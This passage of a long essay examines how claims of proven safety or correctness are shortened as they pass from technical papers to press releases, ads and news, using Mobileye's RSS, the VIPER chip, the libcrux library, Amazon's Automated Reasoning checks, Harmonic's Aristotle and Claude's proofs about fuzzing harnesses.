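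RSS can differ from everyday judgment about who is responsible for a crash when something blocks the view. Suppose a car follows another on a highway at a safe gap. The car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower, with no room to swerve, hits that vehicle. The follower is not responsible under RSS, because it was allowed to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The RSS paper accepts that such a crash may have no clear culprit. It makes this assumption because a driver who always planned for a stopped vehicle hidden by the car ahead would need a gap of about 45 m at 30 m/s, even with very hard braking of 10 m/s², and people commonly keep much less.

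The rules for pedestrians rest on similar judgments. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority. In the paper's example, a standing pedestrian may speed up at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of half a second and then brakes at 2 m/s². The pedestrian moves 25 cm in each phase, so the car must be able to stop at least 50 cm away. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible.

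Critics asked whether the model was mainly a way to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, rejected this, noting that the rules oblige a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. Shashua also challenged critics to find an accident for which RSS and common sense assign blame differently. Mobileye had found none among 37 scenarios that cover 99.4% of about six million American crashes. Looking for such disagreements is a good way to test whether a specification captures what people mean by safe, though the result would be more convincing if someone other than the model's inventors had judged the cases.

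### The part without a proof

The blame theorem covers planning, the part of the software that decides what the car should do next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list ways the car could still be to blame for a crash: all its sensors could break, a tyre could burst, the software could have a serious bug, or the car could misperceive what is around it. They aimed to keep the chance of such an accident to one in a billion per hour. In the bound P(H) ≤ ε + δ, the planning proof makes ε zero, so all the remaining risk is in δ.

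To support the figure for perception, they gave a statistical argument. A car would carry three separate sensing systems, such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and would follow the majority. Suppose each system misses a real danger with probability at most p and reports a false one with probability at most p. The chance that the majority makes either mistake is then at most 6cp², where c measures how much more often two systems err together than they would by chance. If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the bound is 6 in ten billion. Engineers could then test each system on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

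The bound depends heavily on c. If two systems always fail together, c equals 1/p, or 100,000, and the bound becomes 6 in 100,000, which is 100,000 times worse. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Mobileye argues that a camera would then tend to miss objects while lidar would tend to report objects that are not there, so the two would seldom make the same error. That is a reasonable engineering assumption, but someone has to confirm it on real roads in bad weather.

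### From the paper to the press release

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also wrote a summary for general readers, "A Plan to Develop Safe Autonomous Vehicles. And Prove It." Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* printed passages in the inventors' voice that appear to come from it. The passages define a safe state as one with no risk that the car will cause an accident, even if other vehicles do something unpredictable or reckless. They claim that as long as the car stays within the rules, "the planning module itself will never cause an accident".

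The phrase "planning module" excludes sensors and tyres from the promise, at least for readers who know what a planning module is. But the summary omits two conditions from the paper. In the paper, a car is safe only against manoeuvres within set limits on how hard others brake, accelerate and move sideways, and a reckless driver may well exceed them. In the example above, when the front car brakes at 10 m/s², a car that kept the required gap hits it at 7.9 m/s. Under the paper's definitions, the front driver is to blame, so the summary is still true if "cause" means "be responsible under RSS". General readers can't know that it has this meaning, because the summary also replaces "blame" with "cause".

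On 17 October 2017 Intel, which had recently bought Mobileye, announced the model in a press release headed "Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles". The first paragraph kept the condition about blame, promising a car that "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". Further down, the release described the safe state as one in which the car cannot cause an accident "no matter what action is taken by other vehicles", which contradicts the paper's limits on other drivers. The release did not mention sensor errors, burst tyres or software bugs, and it no longer confined the guarantee to planning. It quoted Shashua as saying that self-driving cars cannot avoid accidents caused by things beyond their control.

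### The headlines

Many journalists kept the condition about blame, which was at the top of the release. CDRinfo's *Intel and Mobileye Offer Present Algorithms* reported a system that "it says" stops cars from causing accidents where they are at fault, which also attributes the claim to its source. Solomon, in *Mobileye's CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars*, described a model for deciding who is to blame and software that would help to avoid collisions. "Help avoid" is weaker than the theorem but probably describes a real car more accurately.

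Electronic Design's *Formula Accounts for Fault in Self-Driving Vehicle Accidents* included the condition in its headline but left it out of the text, which promised a car that "does not cause accidents". *Intel Unveils Model for Safe Driverless Cars* (Baumer and Saddan, 2017) made a similar promise in its subheading and repeated the release's statement about the actions of other vehicles.

The headline of Edelstein (2017), *Intel Wants to Use Math to Prove Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, goes well beyond the article. Edelstein explains that RSS is meant to stop self-driving cars from causing crashes, not to eliminate crashes. Edelstein also says that the calculation relies on known factors such as reaction times, and that a car would pass parked cars slowly enough to stop for someone who walked out. The article doesn't mention sensor failures, which the release also left out.

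The headline furthest from the theorem, FutureFive New Zealand's *Intel proves that autonomous vehicles are safe* (2017), appeared thirteen days after the announcement, above an article that repeated Intel's wording about blame. Intel had offered a way to prove safety, but the headline presented the proof as complete. It also referred to autonomous vehicles in general, although the theorem, even in its strongest form, applied only on the condition that cars follow the RSS rules.

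### How the company retold it

Shashua was sometimes more careful in speech than the press release had been. Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reported that in May 2018 he promised that the car's actions "would never cause an accident", then added that after an accident the company would need to show that it "did not have a sensing mistake". The same month, The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) reported him arguing that no company can guarantee there will never be an accident, only that its own car will never cause one. Both times he used "cause" where the paper uses "blame".

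Five years later, Mobileye made a bolder claim in its blog post *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023). The post stated the company's belief that any car following the five rules "will never cause an accident" and will respond safely to any dangerous situation it might meet, then invited outsiders to find a scenario that RSS cannot handle. Further down, it explains that the software calculates "reasonable worst-case assumptions", which implies that the guarantee has limits, but the conditions it gives do not include sensor errors.

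| Statement | "Blame" or "cause" | Limits on other road users | Sensors and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Blame | Set out in detail | Listed as exceptions |
| Passages in Engadget | Cause | Contradicted | Hinted at by "planning module" |
| Intel, first paragraph | Blame | Missing | Missing |
| Intel, on the safe state | Cause | Contradicted | Missing |
| Headline in FutureFive New Zealand | Neither | Missing | Missing |
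| Shashua, quoted in Xconomy | Cause | Missing | Sensing stated |
| Mobileye, 2023 | Cause | Mentioned further down | Missing |

The change from "blame" to "cause" is the easiest to overlook and may matter most. Even ordinary readers who don't know the paper's technical definition of "blame" would recognise it as a judgment that somebody has to make, but "cause" sounds like a physical fact. The car that runs into the stationary vehicle on the highway is blameless under RSS, but most people would say that it helped cause the crash.

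Mobileye has also published more careful wording. Its *RSS Explained* describes not causing an accident as "the goal". Another Mobileye page separates perception from driving policy and defines a critical perception failure as one that will lead to an accident. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls the question of how safe is safe enough "unsettled". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), written by researchers for other researchers, also keeps the main condition of the no-collision theorem, describing RSS as rules that would lead to zero accidents "if followed by all cars in traffic".

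### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

David Manheim, who researches AI risk, brought RSS into the debate about AI safety in 2024 to answer critics who doubted that proofs could be useful for physical systems in a world full of people. In an online post, Manheim proposed building a safe car in layers, with a verified operating-system kernel at the bottom. Engineers would estimate how often the sensors fail, and RSS would define safe driving. A neural network could still do the driving, but a simple, verified program would block any command that broke the rules. The post originally said it was provable that if other cars followed the law, cars obeying RSS would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

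Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, called this a misrepresentation. The road might be more slippery than the car's software estimated, the software might misread the road's layout, or an obstruction might force the car out of its marked lanes. Habryka also wrote, mistakenly, that RSS did not mention pedestrians. Habryka later acknowledged that the paper covers them, but objected that it does so briefly and assumes that they follow the rules too. Habryka's broader complaint was that RSS proves something about a simplified world. Whether such a result carries over to real streets is the central question in the argument over provably safe AI, so a post on that subject needed to address it.

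Manheim conceded that "have accidents" should have been "cause accidents" and corrected the sentence. He also added the conditions that no pedestrian jumps out where the car cannot avoid them, nobody else acts illegally, and no meteor or lightning strikes the car.

Tom Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a system would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance. He suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" is a mathematical term for "apart from", and measuring its progress by how far researchers shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and changed the title too, adding "modulo assumptions". Another participant had suggested something similar when the field was choosing its name and regretted that it had not caught on, but admitted that the phrase is neither short nor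 catchy.

Manheim stood by the underlying claim, which he said had always been narrow. Habryka objected that neither of them cared about responsibility, and that the post had been about proving certain outcomes impossible. Manheim answered that if "safe" meant that no harm ever happened around a system, the only safe AI would be a dictator powerful enough to control every outcome. No driver, human or machine, can get anywhere and be certain of never hitting someone who leaps out from behind an obstacle. Where many people and machines interact, safety comes from guaranteeing that each follows rules that keep foreseeable dangers low. He compared this to making software free of known technical vulnerabilities, which is worth doing even though a fraudster can still trick an employee into giving away a password.

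Manheim's defence answers the objection about pedestrians well. Human drivers also rely on other people behaving within limits, and a standard that allowed no such reliance would rule out every car. The defence answers Habryka's slippery-road objection less well. In the wet-road example, everyone obeys the law, the sensors measure the gap correctly, no meteor falls, and the car still hits the one in front at 13.5 m/s because its own brakes are weaker than the formula assumed. Manheim had left braking to ordinary engineering analysis. The corrected sentence adds conditions but doesn't mention brakes, so a reader has to rely on the words "modulo assumptions" in the title.

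## What companies claim about verified products

Mobileye described a finished proof too broadly. Sellers have also advertised proofs that were unfinished, or that nobody had run. In two such cases, VIPER and libcrux, outside specialists compared the advertising with the proof in detail. VIPER is the microprocessor whose proofs Cohn worked on in the 1980s, and libcrux is an encryption library in use today.

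### VIPER

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for equipment whose failure could kill people. In 1987 two of the designers wrote that they had used mathematical methods to prove that the "gate-level realisations" conform to the specification. A 1988 advertisement described VIPER as the first microprocessor on the market with both a mathematical specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

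In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a review for NASA, Brock and Hunt (1991) compared both statements with the evidence. The advertisement replaced the gate-level design, which is a description of a circuit, with the chip, a physical object. Fetzer had attacked this step from description to object. The proof about descriptions was also unfinished. MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines* that the designers' own article made clear that they were still building part of it.

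They had planned to describe the processor at four levels and prove that the levels matched. The top level describes how each instruction affects the registers and memory, as a programmer sees it. The "major-state machine" adds the stages of carrying out an instruction, such as fetching it and reading memory. The block model describes the main components, such as the arithmetic unit. The gate level specifies the individual logic gates in enough detail to manufacture a chip.

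| Link between levels | What Brock and Hunt found |
|---|---|
| Top level and major-state machine | Proved, with a computer checking each step |
| Major-state machine and block model | No proof attempted |
| Top level and block model, directly | Proof started but not finished |
| Block model and gate level | Simulated, without a proof that the tests covered every case |

Cohn, at Cambridge, produced the finished proof. It took six months and more than a million steps of inference, and it exposed errors in the major-state description that an earlier hand proof had missed. Cohn then tried to connect the top level directly to the block model instead, so the only complete proof was no longer part of the argument for the chip.

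Cohn's second proof had passed seven million steps when the work stopped. She had calculated what the block model does for every kind of instruction, and the designers found no obvious mistakes in the results. For an addition, one description keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit sum and the other keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. The two results are fairly obviously the same, but nobody had proved it, and other comparisons were much less clear.

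Engineers checked the gates against the block model by feeding the same inputs to the model and the circuit and comparing the outputs. Trying every input would have taken far too long, so they used a shortcut called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. A set of such tests would be as good as a proof if it were shown to cover every case. The engineers ran more than 6,000 test patterns but never showed that these covered every case.

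The shortcut does little to reduce the testing that arithmetic needs. Checking the carry from an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits and about 17 billion for VIPER's 32. The engineers therefore tested the arithmetic unit in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the circuitry that joins them. They had also written the block model in one language for proof and another for simulation, and the two versions were linked only by hand translation.

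Even a complete chain would have left out some of what buyers cared about. The top-level specification assumed that nobody resets the processor, steps it through a program one instruction at a time or signals an error from outside, and that the memory always answers. One of VIPER's safety features was to halt if the memory failed to answer in time, but the specification excluded that case. The designers knew about the omission but did not feel confident about extending their method to cover it.

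The formal specification also described addition only as an operation on strings of bits. According to the informal manual, VIPER would stop when a sum grew too large, but the specification never defined signed numbers, so a programmer had no definition from which to prove that a VIPER program correctly adds two whole numbers.

Brock and Hunt concluded that engineers had verified VIPER in the traditional sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking, and that claims of formal verification were "unfounded". Their employer, Computational Logic, was developing its own verified processor, which the report repeatedly compares favourably with VIPER. That is a reason to treat the findings with caution, but the VIPER team did not contest them. MacKenzie describes a faxed draft signed by John Cullyer, who had led the team, with "agreed" written repeatedly in the margin.

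In the foreword, project leader John Kershaw acknowledged that Cohn's proof was incomplete in several areas of computer arithmetic. He also accepted the point made by Fetzer and others that nobody can claim, "in strictly mathematical terms", to have proved a physical device correct. This second concession applies to every chip, so a buyer learns nothing about VIPER in particular from it. Brock and Hunt, by contrast, were complaining about missing links between descriptions, which mathematics could have supplied.

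### The lawsuit over VIPER

Charter Technologies, a small English firm, signed a contract with the ministry in 1988 to sell and support software tools for VIPER. The technical press was reporting that mathematicians had proved the design free of faults. But customers did not want to give up processors they knew, and VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses. By the time of the lawsuit, one defence project had adopted it, and its only civil use was in signals for railway crossings in Australia.

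In January 1991 Charter took the ministry to the High Court. One of its complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by calling the design proved. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before the hearing, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof. Brock and Hunt credit the 1988 advertisement, which helped to spread the claim, to Digby Dyke, who was Charter's managing director by 1989.

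While the case was pending, a member of Parliament asked about VIPER's safety. Kenneth Carlisle, a defence minister, replied that there was "debate among theoreticians" about how far VIPER could be called proved, and that nobody had yet found an error in the design. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, he also said the ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical computer system. Three years earlier, another minister had expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

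The statement about errors was true, and VIPER may well have been an excellent design. But other suppliers also sold well-tested processors, and the advertisement had offered buyers more than that. The disagreement was not confined to theoreticians. Seven weeks before Carlisle's answer, the ministry had issued a standard for safety-critical software that used "formal proof" only in the logicians' strict sense. The standard put a "rigorous argument" of the kind found in scientific papers in a separate category and did not accept it as a substitute for a formal proof.

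After the case collapsed, Martyn Thomas, the head of the software company Praxis, defended the original claim. He argued that if only formal proofs counted, most of mathematics would be unproved, and that the ordinary standards of mathematicians were good enough for engineering. This is a fair reply to the objection that parts of the VIPER argument were informal, but it does not cover the parts for which nobody had a complete argument, formal or informal. Cohn had described the results for additions, subtractions and comparisons as "neither obviously correct nor incorrect".

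### libcrux and its slogans

The Paris company Cryspen develops libcrux, a collection of encryption routines that other programs use. Many are new methods meant to resist quantum computers, including ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. The abstract of the 2025 conference talk *High-Assurance Post-Quantum Cryptography* described libcrux's post-quantum code as formally verified and already part of the Firefox browser, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the messaging app Signal.

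On an early package page, *libcrux*, Cryspen described the whole product as "a formally verified cryptographic library" and referred readers to other documents for details. In January 2024, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues explained in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* how they proved that their ML-KEM code never crashes and computes the right function.

The page for a later release, Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4*, has the slogan "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library" at the top. But the text below warns that the library is in pre-release and that nobody has verified the compiled programs against side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as timing. Each component also has a status badge. The "verified" badge means only that "most (or all)" of the component's code is verified, and another badge means that most or all of it is not yet verified.

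A buyer of VIPER would have had to find the designers' technical papers to learn the conditions. Here the conditions are a few lines below the slogan, which is better. But people can repeat the slogan without the text beneath it, and a developer can't tell from "most (or all)" which lines to distrust.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in the specifications or proofs. Later versions of the paper call Cryspen "CE Labs". Nadim Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software and so works in the same field as Cryspen. In May 2026 Symbolic Software also released a rival to one of the libraries it had criticised and advertised it as faster.

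One of the nine dates from November 2025, when the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. Some processors lack an instruction that the library uses, and the unverified code that replaced it was wrong. Another bug, in byte order, caused decryption failures in Signal.

A third involved a counter in hpke-rs. Each encrypted message needs a number that never repeats under the same key, because a repeat can let an attacker read or forge messages. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains that the counter had 32 bits, so in the versions that users run it would silently return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. A server sending a thousand messages a second under one key would reach that number in about fifty days. Other findings were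 much less serious. One reduced the number of possible signing keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many for anyone to search.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan admitted introducing the November bug and wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) listed three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM.

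The simplest to follow is a rounding error. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits, and to expand a compressed number y again it multiplies by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing and drops the remainder. The specification should therefore have read

(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

but its author had written 1664 in place of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That is the right constant for the compression step, which divides by 3329. With d = 1 and y = 1, the correct answer is (3329 + 1) / 2 = 1665, and the specification gave (3329 + 1664) / 2, which rounds down to 2496. Symbolic Software overstates the error slightly by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input. With d = 11 and y = 0, both give zero.

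Users were not affected, because the running code had the right formula. The code and the specification disagreed, so a finished proof was impossible, and trying to check one would have exposed the mistake. Nobody found it that way because the build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant file without checking it. Symbolic Software argues that a finished proof would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition, but the disagreement between the two ruled out such a proof.

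The third fault was a supporting lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4095 each fit in a single bit, which can hold only 0 or 1. The checker would have rejected this, but the build skipped files that were slow to check unless someone changed a setting. Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automated process that changed it. Cryspen's status document listed the file containing the lemma as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax". Bhargavan had assured readers in his reply that Cryspen re-verifies all the code before accepting any change.

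A week later, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) described a fourth fault, a wrong specification for an instruction used in ML-DSA. The proofs assumed that specification was correct, so they were unsound.

Whether Bhargavan's sentence was true depends on what "verified code" means. None of the three ML-KEM faults was a bug in the running program, but there were several bugs if the term includes the specifications and proofs. Most users would take the narrower meaning and want to know whether the program works. But "verified" also means that someone has checked the code in a particular way, and nobody had checked these files that way.

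### Boundary failures and Amazon's library

Kobeissi calls the gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has actually verified "verification theatre". The paper sorts the failures into five types, all at the verification boundary. In terms of the four kinds of condition in the first section, the nine bugs in unverified code are cases where the deployed system contained more than the proof covered. The specification failures are the two wrong ML-KEM formulas and a missing step in the description of encryption. The false lemma and the wrong instruction belong to the trusted base, because the proof relied on them without checking them.

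Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of the cryptographic library that Amazon's cloud division publishes and found the same five types of failure. The two projects differed in how systematically they documented what was verified, whether they re-ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. If the same failures turn up in a well-run project, a buyer shouldn't treat a list of exceptions as a sign of poor work. A project without such a list probably has exceptions it hasn't recorded.

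In April 2026 Kobeissi examined hax, which translates Cryspen's Rust programs into a language where a checker can prove things about them. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses "facade" for proofs that people do run but that cover less than they seem to. It gives the example of a deliberately faulty routine for preparing a signing key, which sets a bit that it should clear. On the next line, an "assume" command, which has no effect when the program runs, makes the checker accept that the bit is clear. The checker approved the whole routine because these two facts contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction. A contract whose assumptions are false also holds automatically, but here the false assumption entered the proof without appearing in the final claim.

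Kobeissi wrote these examples to test the tool rather than finding them in Cryspen's products. He also accepts in the post that hax provides genuine verification for simpler code, such as loops with a fixed number of steps.

### How Cryspen responded

Bhargavan's reply is one of the clearest statements of a conditional guarantee by any vendor. Bhargavan wrote that a proof about the source code "does not translate to an unconditional mathematical proof for the deployed executable", because users must still trust the proof checker, the compilers and all the unverified code. As evidence, Bhargavan cited the record of HACL*, an older verified library that libcrux draws on. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified code that connects the library to particular machines.

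Bhargavan also wrote about learning to "resist the temptation of simplifying things too much" to reach a larger audience, and announced that Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation and clarifying its policy on security warnings. By April 2026, Cryspen's product page for *libcrux* stated that verification eliminates certain bugs from "large sections of its codebase" and that the library was still in pre-release. Symbolic Software had quoted an earlier description stating that libcrux "has been formally verified". The newer wording is close to a qualified claim, though it does not specify which sections.

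The company was slower to tell users about the bugs. An outside developer had filed the only public warning about the November fault. Cryspen (2026) published a security notice on 12 February that credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen had earlier closed the fixes Symbolic proposed and blocked its account, then adopted the same fixes under the chief executive's name. Cryspen filed further warnings in March, according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi. The post also quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

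According to the same post, 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs. If that is right, a badge reading "most (or all)" could be literally accurate even though about two-fifths of the code lacked a checked proof.

A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* thought Kobeissi's campaign was not proportionate or in good faith, and saw nothing wrong with Cryspen's conduct. Kobeissi's own wording also shifted. The first post begins with Kobeissi interpreting Cryspen's slogans as meaning that libcrux is "free of bugs", but later puts those words in quotation marks as something the company claims. The phrase does not appear on the product page or in the package descriptions. This does not weaken the technical findings, which anyone can check against the public source code, but it is the same kind of change that Kobeissi was objecting to.

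### AI products sold with proofs

Customers of AI vendors ask questions in ordinary language, and a person or program must translate each question into logic before a proof can begin. The proof covers only the translated question, so if the translation is wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to the answer.

Amazon's cloud division sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a customer's own rules. When Amazon previewed the feature in December 2024, it promised that "mathematically sound" checks would "prevent factual errors" from hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. When Amazon made the feature generally available in August 2025, it promised to "minimize" hallucinations, with "up to 99% verification accuracy".

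The system first uses a language model to turn a document, such as a company's leave policy, into logical rules, which the customer can review and correct. Then, each time the chatbot answers, language models translate the question and answer into the same logic, and a conventional program called a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. Only the solver's step is mathematically sound in the strict sense. The 99% accuracy figure describes the whole process, including translation, not the proof alone. Researchers at Amazon later published benchmark results in which the system was over 99% reliable at not approving invalid answers. If a check wrongly passed 1% of bad answers, a service that produced 5,000 bad answers a day would let through 50.

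Suppose a leave policy allows parental leave after twelve months of service, except for casual staff, and the first stage misses the exception. An employee writes, "I've been here two years on a casual contract. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot wrongly answers yes. The solver has a rule about months of service but none about contracts, so it correctly finds that the answer follows from its rules.

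Amazon warns in its user guide that a "valid" result covers only the parts of a text that the rules have variables for. In the guide's example, a pupil's request to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note could pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. Amazon also states that the checks ignore material unrelated to the rules and do not protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a text. These are good disclosures, but a manager choosing a product is more likely to read the announcement than the guide.

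Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, makes a stronger promise. Its chief executive, Tudor Achim, told TechCrunch in July 2025 that the company guarantees no hallucinations in the quantitative subjects its system Aristotle supports. Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, so a checker can confirm every step. This gives Harmonic a better basis for a guarantee than Amazon has, because a false step cannot get through unless the checker has a fault.

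But Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement means what the user asked. In November 2025 Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124 in a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks whether all large enough numbers are sums of distinct powers of certain bases. This version allowed the zeroth power, so the number 1 was available for every base. Mathematicians soon pointed out that a harder version, from a 1996 paper, did not allow this and was left unsettled by the proof. A user who had typed the harder question and received a checked proof of the easier one could reasonably call that a hallucination, even though the proof was correct.

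Achim limits the claim to "quantitative" subjects, which restricts the topic of a question but doesn't cover errors in translating it into a formal statement. A qualified claim would be that Aristotle's proofs are correct for the formal statements it displays, and that users should check that those statements match their questions.

### Who drops the conditions and who restores them

The people who worked on the proofs usually wrote down the conditions. The shortest claims came from people with other aims, or appeared in places with another purpose. VIPER reached the market partly because the government wanted defence laboratories to turn more of their research into products, and Charter needed customers for its tools. Bhargavan attributed the oversimplification at Cryspen to a wish to reach more people. Symbolic Software writes, more harshly, that an honest description of such a library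 "does not sell".

| Product | Short claim | Where the conditions were | What brought them forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | "a proof that the chip conforms to it" | Technical papers by the designers and Cohn | A review that NASA commissioned |
| libcrux | "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library" | Notes below the slogan and a status file, which was partly wrong | Kobeissi's audit of the public code |
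| Automated Reasoning checks | "mathematically sound" | The user guide | Amazon's own later wording, in part |
| Aristotle | No hallucinations in quantitative subjects | The formal statement of each result | Mathematicians who read the statement |

In the first two cases, the corrections came from specialists whose firms had competing interests. Such critics have a reason to exaggerate, but unlike most customers, they also have the skill to read a proof and a motive to spend weeks on it. VIPER's designers agreed with Brock and Hunt, and Cryspen adopted Kobeissi's fixes, which is better evidence that the critics were right than how independent they were.

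Critics also need access. The manufacturers of VIPER treated its gate-level design as proprietary, so Brock and Hunt had to work from technical reports and interviews with the team. Kobeissi could copy libcrux and read the build settings, and published three faults within hours of Bhargavan's invitation to find some. Anyone can copy and read a Lean proof if its author releases it. Outsiders can test the models that translate questions for Amazon's checks, but cannot inspect them. The customer's rules are usually private, so often only the customer can notice that an exception is missing.

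## What news coverage keeps and drops

Suppliers write the first short version of a guarantee, and journalists shorten it again. For example, news sites in several languages covered an October 2026 report within two days. The report was about work that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had done with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Claude wrote computer-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

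### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The developers of these libraries already tested them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. They had written small test programs, called harnesses, that pass the data to the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned these harnesses into theorems. Engineers compile the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and add checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. Software then generates a theorem stating that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory errors and no failed assertions (checks that developers write into their own code). Claude writes a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it.

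Claude did this for 239 test programs. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

All four kinds of condition from the first section apply. The world model formally describes a RISC-V processor and Linux running a single-threaded program. The specification is the harness, because "never crashes" refers to what the harness does with the library. The trusted base includes Rocq and the computer it runs on. The deployed system usually differs from the proved one, since most people run these libraries on other processors. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version, so the theorem does not cover anyone still using the old one.

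The harness is the condition that most limits the guarantee. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that lets a program open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. When a program asks for bytes, the library should limit the request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the total size of the block as the limit. The harness reads only once, so the mistake does no harm there, and the proof succeeds. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which exposed passwords and keys on web servers, was an error of this general type.

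Lim and colleagues want to replace fuzzing harnesses with ones that cover every permitted way of using a library. They have built such harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as challenges, because proofs about them are much harder. They therefore have a reason to stress the weakness of the existing approach, but anyone can check their example by hand.

### How the news reported it

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) opens with the broadest form of the idea, that the world needs "ways to prove that code is free of bugs" and that formal verification could provide this guarantee. The summary line is narrower and refers to "security properties". The fifth of the six chapters covers the limitations.

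EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) named the property and its scope in the headline. The line below it gave the 64 MB limit and the modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. The article also said that the guarantee does not rule out other bugs in the libraries. The story takes about a minute to read, so even a short article has room for a proof's conditions.

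The headline of Rockweew's (2026) article for the Brazilian site TecStudio, *Claude da Anthropic gera 180 milhões de linhas de prova*, promises to "guarantee secure code automatically". The article begins with the high cost of proving that software is free of errors in all situations, and credits Anthropic with changing this. Much further down, it reports that Anthropic acknowledges "formally verified" does not mean "free of errors", lists the strict conditions, and points out that people run these libraries on different hardware. It ends by telling Brazilian developers that they will soon be able to rely more on AI-written code without exhaustive manual review.

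The Russian site OpenNET used a neutral headline, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), which mentions only that Anthropic is developing a technique for verifying existing software. The article ends with a warning that the proofs leave out problems with multiple threads, libraries that a program loads as it runs, and faulty hardware. The headline of Smith's DevOps.com feature, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), reads as if the proofs covered the libraries as a whole.

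| | EconoTimes | Rockweew | OpenNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope in the headline | Test programs | "Secure code" | None claimed |
| Inputs up to 64 MB | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Type of processor | Stated | Stated as a limit | Stated |
| Proof covers only the harness's use of the library | Stated as "specified entry points" | Missing | Missing |
| Other problems remain possible | Stated | Stated | Stated |

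All three stories kept the size limit, which a journalist can copy in a few words. Two mentioned that the proofs began as tests, but neither explained that the guarantee therefore covers only what each test does. A developer could note every condition in either story and still make the mistake in the double-read example. Three stories are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the specification is harder to report than a number.

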